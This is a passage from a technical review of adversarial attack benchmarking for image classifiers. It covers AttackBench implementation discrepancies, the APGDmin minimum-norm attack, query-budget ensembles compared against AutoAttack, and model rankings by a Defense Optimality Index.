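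Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, give further evidence against relying on a single top-ranked attack. They limited how much an ℓ1 attack may change any single pixel value and measured how often it still succeeded. A limit can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations, so a perfect attack would never do better with it, but APGD did in two of their 18 settings. On an ImageNet vision transformer, its success rate rose from 63.5% to 67.3% under a limit of 4/255, so the run without the limit had missed adversarial examples. FMN succeeded on 76% of the images for the same model and total budget. APGD had been the best ℓ1 attack on ImageNet in AttackBench, with a score of 98%.

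Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all of them rescale the gradient, as DDN does, and none of the attacks ranked first uses a fixed step size. Few use momentum or Adam. These findings are correlations, since the benchmark doesn't include tests that remove individual features from an attack, but they agree with the earlier results for DDN and APGD.

### One attack, several results

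The same attack often scored very differently depending on whose code ran it:

| Attack and data | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| APGD, ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9% | original code, 36.2% |
| APGD, ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97% | original code, 39.1% |
| BIM, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88% | ART, 23% |
| FMN, ℓ2, undefended CIFAR-10 model | original code, 97.6% | Foolbox, 66.2% |

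For APGD in ART, the cause was a default setting that starts the attack from five random points at each ε, while the other two versions start from one. The extra starts used up the 2,000 queries before the search could reach the smaller values of ε. With a single fixed ε and no query limit, the same five starts would make the attack stronger, so part of this gap comes from the benchmark's rules. On ImageNet, the original APGD code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR by default. Cinà and colleagues mention this difference but don't test whether it accounts for the whole gap of almost 60 points.

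Some attacks scored low only because their code did not run properly. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model in ℓ2, Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack made 634 forward passes and no backward passes per image. It succeeded on 5.4% of the images, probably those the model already misclassified. On an adversarially trained model in ℓ∞, where it reached its gradient steps, it scored 90.7%. Torchattacks' APGD stopped after one forward pass when it attacked images in batches, but it tied for first place at 98.5% when it attacked them one at a time. The developers' own Brendel–Bethge code crashes if the model classifies any starting image correctly, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during its projection.

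These gaps show how much it can matter that users report their library's version, as Rauber and colleagues requested. A paper that reports only "APGD" could have used an attack that comes within a few points of the best known distances or one that gets only a quarter of the way there.

### Auto-PGD as a minimum-norm attack

None of the attacks in AttackBench scored 100%, so a combination should do better than any single attack. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues built such combinations using only minimum-norm attacks. Their pool contains FMN, DDN, ALMA, σ-zero, PDPGD, the related PDGD, and APGDmin, a new version of APGD that finds small perturbations without a separate search over ε.

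APGDmin keeps APGD's projected gradient steps but gives each image its own radius. The radius starts at a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, then shrinks or grows by much the same rule as in FMN. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At its checkpoints, APGDmin halves the step size and continues from the closest adversarial example, whereas APGD returns to the point with the highest loss. One APGDmin run replaces the ten APGD runs that AttackBench needed.

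### Dividing a fixed number of queries

Each attack in the pool can run for up to 500 iterations, or 1,000 queries. The pool includes the ordinary run, targeted runs at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most attacks, five runs from random starting points. For each image, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest distance any run reached, and call the resulting curve the attack frontier. In ℓ2 the full pool amounts to roughly 95 runs, or 95,000 queries per image, which is too many for routine use. They therefore looked for the best way to use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries.

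The search is greedy. It starts with no attacks and considers every possible increase in an attack's queries, in units of 100. For each increase, it divides the resulting rise in average optimality over a set of training models by the number of added queries. It makes the increase with the highest ratio, recomputes all the gains and continues until the queries run out. Suppose 100 queries of FMN would add 0.6 points and 700 queries of APGDmin would add 2.8. FMN adds 0.006 points per query and APGDmin only 0.004, so the search adds FMN first. After that, APGDmin may add less than 2.8 points, because FMN has already found some of the same examples. The method is not guaranteed to find the best division of queries, but a user can start with 4,000 queries and later extend the same run to 8,000 or 12,000.

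Scionis and colleagues chose the divisions using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. At 12,000 queries they divided them like this:

| Norm | Queries per attack |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500, PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGDmin 9,000, PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100, ALMA 3,000, APGDmin 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDmin 7,500, PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

DDN, the best single ℓ2 attack in AttackBench, received no queries, while ALMA, which had failed badly on two models there, received a quarter of them. An ensemble gains most from an attack that succeeds where the others fail, so one that does fairly well everywhere may add little. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, more than 70% of the queries went to random restarts. This agrees with the 2021 results for FMN and Brendel–Bethge, which lost much of their advantage when run only once from a single starting point.

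All the solvers ran with their default hyperparameters, except PDPGD in ℓ0. The pool doesn't include HO-FMN, so these experiments don't show whether a tuned FMN would get a larger share.

### The ensembles against AutoAttack

To compare AutoAttack with the ensembles over the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens out as it falls, the lines lie above it, which makes AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is. They also compared robust accuracy at the standard budgets, including one of 12 for CIFAR-10 in ℓ1. The table covers the 13 models that the search had not used:

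| Norm | Optimality: AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Standard ε: ensemble equal or better | Standard ε: average gap in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 10 of 13 models | ensemble lower by 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 13 of 13 | ensemble lower by 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack lower by 0.2 points |

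The last two columns are for 12,000 queries, and lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensembles did best in ℓ2, where 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models at the standard budget. The largest differences were on ImageNet, where one model kept 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard budget. The ensemble tied with it on four models and beat it on one. On the model where the ensemble trailed most, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 32.2% and the ensemble to 33.1%. The average gap is 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 images used per model. Scionis and colleagues note that their search optimised the whole curve rather than this one point. They also suggest that attacks in ℓ∞ are close to their limit because most research has concentrated on that norm.

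AutoAttack also needs fewer queries in ℓ∞, using between 192 and 6,691 per image on these models, while the largest ensemble always uses 12,000. For a single result at 8/255, AutoAttack is still the better choice because it is slightly stronger and needs less computation. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version. The ℓ0 ensemble reached an optimality of 98.1% to 99.8% on the 13 models, measured against its own pool.

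### Curves that cross

Scionis and colleagues had full curves for 30 models, so they could test whether models rank the same at the standard budget as at other budgets. They show one pair of models in ℓ2 and one in ℓ∞ whose order reverses at larger budgets. In the ℓ2 example, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations has a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the standard budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for a network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. In the ℓ∞ example, two ImageNet models have 54.1% and 45.3% at 4/255.

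They also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The CIFAR-10 pool makes large shifts more likely, since only four of its models had trained against ℓ2 perturbations alone. Some of the movement may also mean little, because many models have similar accuracies at very small and very large budgets, where a few images can change their order. Still, Risse and colleagues had found similar reversals among four models in 2020, using weaker attacks, so the instability doesn't depend on one pool or one attack.

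Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing an ε, using an index that mirrors the one for attacks. For each image they take the largest distance that any model withstands, and call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A model's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. The ranking was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries for six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, and changed only slightly for the other two.

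The index and robust accuracy at the standard budget can rank models differently. One CIFAR-10 network has the highest ℓ∞ score, 87.7%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 66.7%, behind two networks with 67.9% and 67.8% and scores of about 84%. Its curve must therefore lie above theirs at some other budgets, but the other two are still better for a user who cares about 8/255. The index removes the choice of ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, including budgets so large that they may change what the picture shows. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the curve too, since an area doesn't show at which budgets a model is robust.

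The choice of norm had an even larger effect. The network that came first in ℓ∞ was 13th of 20 in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. A network trained against ℓ1 perturbations came first in ℓ1 and third in ℓ0 and ℓ2, but 16th in ℓ∞. On ImageNet the rankings agreed more, with the same three models near the top in all four norms.

### What the frontier depends on

The attack frontier is the best result of one pool of attacks. An optimality of 99.6% means that an ensemble comes close to what the full pool can find, but the true minimum perturbations may be smaller. A shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend for comparing defences also depends on the pool. They reject a new model without further tests if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. However, a stronger attack from outside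 the pool could also lower the established model's curve and reverse the order.

Building the frontier also takes a great deal of computation, because every attack in the pool has to run in full on the reference models. The limits of 4,000 to 12,000 queries don't include this computation. Scionis and colleagues published their reference pool so that anyone adding an attack has to run only the new one.

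The most serious limitation is that every attack in the pool relies on gradients, which some defences mask. The pool has no gradient-free attack, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable components. Gradient-free attacks could be added, since the ensembles need only a distance for each image, but the definition of a query would have to be broadened because these attacks make no backward passes.
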